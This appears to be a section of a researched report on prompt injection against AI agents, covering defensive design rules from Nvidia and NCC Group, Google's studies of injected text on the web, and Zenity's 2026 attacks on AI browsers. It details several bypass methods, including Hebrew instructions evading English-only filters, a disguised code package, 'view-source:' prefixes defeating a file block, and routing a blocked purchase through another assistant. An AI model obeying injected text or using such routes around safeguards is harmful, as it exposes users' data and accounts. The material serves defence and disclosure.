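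Bargury concedes that hard boundaries also make agents less useful, and compares them to a surgeon who removes a whole organ to be safe. He says vendors under pressure to win customers have been removing them. Anthropic had been reluctant to let Claude browse the web, Microsoft had removed links that Copilot generated, and OpenAI had kept its web-browsing agent, Operator, in a separate experimental product. By July 2025, according to Bargury, all three companies had dropped these limits. His post promises a simple solution but breaks off mid-sentence before giving one, presumably as a joke.

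### Nvidia's rules

Two other talks at Black Hat 2025 offered rules for building agents that stay safe even when the model follows an attacker's instructions. In Nvidia's talk, Harang said developers should assume that injection will happen and that an attacker can use anything the model can see. He also said they should stop trusting the model's output once untrusted text has reached it.

The last rule also applies to text an agent has saved in its own memory. If an agent summarises a poisoned web page and saves the summary, it may read that summary a week later while doing another task. The summary looks like the company's own text, but an attacker may have shaped it, so the software should still treat it as untrusted.

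Such text gets harder to track as agents become more autonomous. Lynch and Harang sort agents by autonomy. The simplest run their steps in a fixed order, so a developer knows in advance where text will go. More flexible agents choose between branches, but the developer can still map them all. The most autonomous can return to earlier steps and use each result to decide what to do next, so the number of possible routes grows exponentially. Limiting these agents' tools is more practical than predicting the text's route.

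Lynch and Harang recommend removing links from the model's output and using only links from fixed sources. This would have stopped the ChatGPT attack, EchoLeak and ForcedLeak from sending out stolen data through image URLs. They also advise developers to isolate the environment where an agent runs commands from sensitive data and from tools with network access, and to require approval more often once untrusted text has entered the agent's context. Cursor's sandbox provides some of this isolation, but it lets commands read files outside the project.

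They are more resigned about false answers, and advise companies to accept the risk, show citations and educate users. These measures would do little against Zenity's false bank details. Bargury had already shown in 2024 that injected text could determine which source Copilot cited.

### Reducing an agent's powers to match what it has read

David Brauchler, a technical director at the security consultancy NCC Group, reached a similar conclusion in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*. A model reads text from its developer, its user, company databases and strangers, all at once. Brauchler argues that developers should trust a model only as much as the least trusted text it has received. The model's powers should therefore change during a conversation. He calls this dynamic capability shifting.

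Suppose an assistant can search an employee's email, open company files and send messages, and the employee asks it to summarise the morning's mail. Before the assistant reads any mail, its context contains only the developer's instructions and the employee's request, so all three tools are available.

The assistant fetches ten messages, nine from colleagues and one from outside the company. The outside message contains instructions to find password-reset emails and forward them. The mail software passes on a label showing where the messages came from. Before the model runs again, ordinary software reads the label and removes the tools for sending email, searching the mailbox and opening files. The model may well follow the instructions and produce a tool call, but the software rejects it because those tools are no longer available in this conversation. The employee still gets a summary.

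The outsider's text can still make the summary false. The chat window must also refuse to load images from addresses that the model writes, because text from the other nine messages, which are already in the context, could leak through those addresses. If the employee wants to send the summary to a manager, they have to do it themselves. The assistant can't safely get its email tool back until the software starts a new conversation that contains neither the outsider's message nor the summary, which the attacker may have influenced. The labels can also be wrong, for instance when an attacker writes from a colleague's hijacked account.

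This rule would stop the Copilot Studio agent from doing its job, because all its tasks began with a message from outside. Brauchler deals with such cases by dividing the work between two models. In his example, a shopper asks for a raincoat. A model with few powers reads the product reviews, which anyone can write, and passes only the coat's ID number to a second model, which can make purchases. The shopper confirms the order. A planted review could still get the wrong coat recommended, but it couldn't make the second model order a hundred coats.

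The same division would work for Zenity's replica. One model would read the incoming email and choose a customer's number from a fixed list. Ordinary software would look up the employee responsible for that customer and forward the email with the customer's details. An attacker could get an email sent to the wrong employee, but couldn't get the customer file sent outside the company. The forwarded email would still contain the attacker's text, so the employee's AI assistant would need the same protection.

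Brauchler also says that approval prompts must show the user the action the software is about to take, not the model's description of that action. In his example, the user thinks they are approving a friend request while the model is calling a tool that transfers money.

He also suggests a test on paper, in which a company takes the plan of a system, imagines an attacker in place of every model that reads untrusted text, and works out what the attacker could reach. In Zenity's replica, the attacker would have had the customer file, a tool for retrieving Salesforce records and an account that could be used to email anyone.

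Neither talk reports how much these designs reduce successful attacks or how much ordinary work they prevent. An assistant can't send email with a tool it doesn't have, but it's unclear how many companies would accept one that loses its tools every morning.

### The case for layered defences

Google responded to Zenity by saying that a layered strategy is crucial. The company has since developed this argument in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, where Gavish (2026) writes that a company can't solve injection permanently because agents keep gaining abilities and the material they read keeps changing. On this view, a vendor needs to keep finding new attacks and updating several imperfect defences.

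Some attacks, such as the one with false bank details on Gemini, involve no action that a hard boundary could block.

Layered defences can also stop more attacks together than any one of them would alone. If three independent defences each missed one attack in ten, only one in a thousand would get past all three. But an attacker can work on the defences one at a time, as Aim Labs did when it got EchoLeak past a classifier, a link filter and a list of approved sites. And if the defences are all models with similar training, the same wording may get past every one.

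The researchers from Nvidia and NCC Group accept layered defences, but they object to a product in which every layer depends on a model's judgement. Lynch and Harang list defence in depth among the ordinary principles that still apply, and Brauchler accepts filters as an additional measure. Google's confirmations for risky actions therefore address their objection better than its classifiers do.

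### How common real attacks are

Google also defended itself in August 2025 by telling SecurityWeek that prompt injection was mostly a subject of academic research into hypothetical attacks and that real attackers rarely used it.

At least one real case had occurred the month before, an attack on Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q. According to Bargury's reconstruction, published on the same page as *Pwn the Enterprise*, a hacker added a malicious prompt to the assistant's public code on 13 July 2025, along with a command that would run the agent with every tool approved and no user confirmation. Amazon released the altered version on 17 July and replaced it about 31 hours later. The hacker first had to break into Amazon's code repository, though, whereas Zenity's attacks needed only an email or a form. One incident is also consistent with real attacks happening "rarely".

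In April 2026, Google published a better test of its own claim. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for known patterns of injected text. The archive collects two to three billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Google explains that many of the early matches were harmless, because people who write about prompt injection quote examples of it. The researchers used Gemini and human reviewers to remove these matches.

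Much of what remained had aims other than theft. SecurityWeek lists pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away from a site, efforts to influence search results and some helpful guidance, as well as malicious attacks. A few pages tried to get an agent to send data out, including one that asked for a computer's password file and the folder where login keys are usually stored. The researchers, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, say they didn't find significant numbers of advanced attacks like those security researchers published in 2025, and conclude that criminals had not yet used that research at scale.

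Other researchers found more to worry about. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports injected text on live websites, including the first attempt its researchers had seen to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements. Khodayari (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, concludes that prompts meant to interfere with AI systems are already part of the web and a growing source of tension between websites and the automated systems that read them. Other real cases include the cryptocurrency scams that Mascellino reported and the recommendations that Microsoft caught companies planting in assistants' memories.

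Zenity (2026) claims to have found an active campaign that steals login details through skills, which are packages of instructions people download to teach an agent a task. Such a campaign would be much closer to the thefts shown in Las Vegas. Zenity announced the finding with a free service for checking skills, and the finding needs independent confirmation.

Google's remark was probably fair at the time, at least for attacks as elaborate as Zenity's. By the middle of 2026 it was out of date for simple attacks on the public web. For attacks on companies, there is little evidence either way. A scan of web pages can't find instructions in a private inbox, support ticket, calendar invitation or shared document, which were the routes Zenity used. Google also left social media for a later study. A successful attack may also go unnoticed in a company's logs, as Tony Redmond warned about Copilot.

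### Zenity's attacks on AI browsers

Zenity returned to Black Hat on 5 August 2026 with attacks on five browsers and browser extensions whose agents can read pages and act on them for the user: OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome and Microsoft Edge with Copilot. The researchers reported more than 20 flaws, according to *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?* (The Indian Express, 2026).

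These products weaken the same-origin policy, a hard boundary that browsers have had for decades. The policy stops one website from reading another's data, so a page of jokes can't read the bank account open in the next tab. An agent that can read both tabs can carry information between them. The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* describes an independent study from early 2026 in which researchers tested seven AI browsers and found that four gave attackers ways around the policy. The researchers report that they carried out an attack on Atlas, in which one website took information from another embedded in it, and found the right conditions for similar attacks on Gemini, Claude and Comet. In such cases, they write, the policy is only as strong as the agent's defences against injection.

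Zenity's attack on Claude began with an email and a request to summarise the inbox. Claude's extension has a tool that runs code on the open page. According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, the researchers got past its safeguards by having Claude load what looked like a harmless code package, which then ran the attacker's program. They copied the victim's Gmail, shared every file in the victim's Google Drive with the attacker and took over Slack and X accounts by reading the login codes that arrived by email. The attack worked even in the mode where Claude is supposed to ask before acting, according to Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*.

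The attack on Atlas got past a soft boundary, its threat filters, and a harder one, its block on purchases. A comment on X led the agent to a page with hidden instructions to message all the victim's WhatsApp contacts. The instructions were in Hebrew, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Browser Flaw Could Let Hackers Spam Your WhatsApp Contacts*, and Gulf News reports that Atlas's filters were built to catch threats in English. In a separate test on Amazon, Atlas filled a shopping cart and added the attacker's address, but OpenAI's controls stopped it from completing the purchase. The researchers then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus placed it.

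Perplexity's experience best shows how hard it is to build a boundary without gaps. A calendar invitation could make Comet read files on the victim's computer, so Perplexity blocked addresses beginning with "file://", the form that browsers use for local files. Zenity got around the block by putting "view-source:" in front of the address, and later got around it again by adding an ending such as ".pdf". Zenity concludes that even hard boundaries are difficult to hold while the agent still follows untrusted instructions. Bargury sounded more confident on the same stage, where he again told vendors to prefer hard boundaries. A list of what Comet could open, instead of what it couldn't, would have left less room for both tricks.

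Reports disagree about which browser did best. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* (2026) ranks Gemini in Chrome first and says the researchers couldn't get it to interfere with local files. The Indian Express says Atlas had the most protections. But Zenity's own page describes an attack in which Gemini used a programming tool already running on the victim's machine to give the attacker control of the machine. Gemini may have refused to open files directly but still reached them through another program.

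The vendors' replies varied as much as they had the year before. Google was the only one of the five to patch everything Zenity reported, according to SC Media, and it paid a $1,000 bounty. The others said they couldn't reproduce some of the flaws, already knew about them or didn't think they were worth fixing. Anthropic classified its reports as "informative", a label companies generally use when they don't plan a fix.

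SecurityWeek wrote that the flaws in Claude and Atlas remained unpatched. But OpenAI said it had deployed an update earlier in the year to address the issue, that it would retire Atlas on 9 August, and that the same protections now covered browsing in the new ChatGPT app. Both accounts could be true if the update stopped the attack Zenity had reported but not others like it.

Some vendors argued that their browsers were behaving as intended, according to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*. Bargury (2026) doesn't dispute this in *PleaseFix*, where he calls the features he attacked "design choices, not vulnerabilities". He objects that the companies chose them while relying mainly on the model's safety training to keep users safe.
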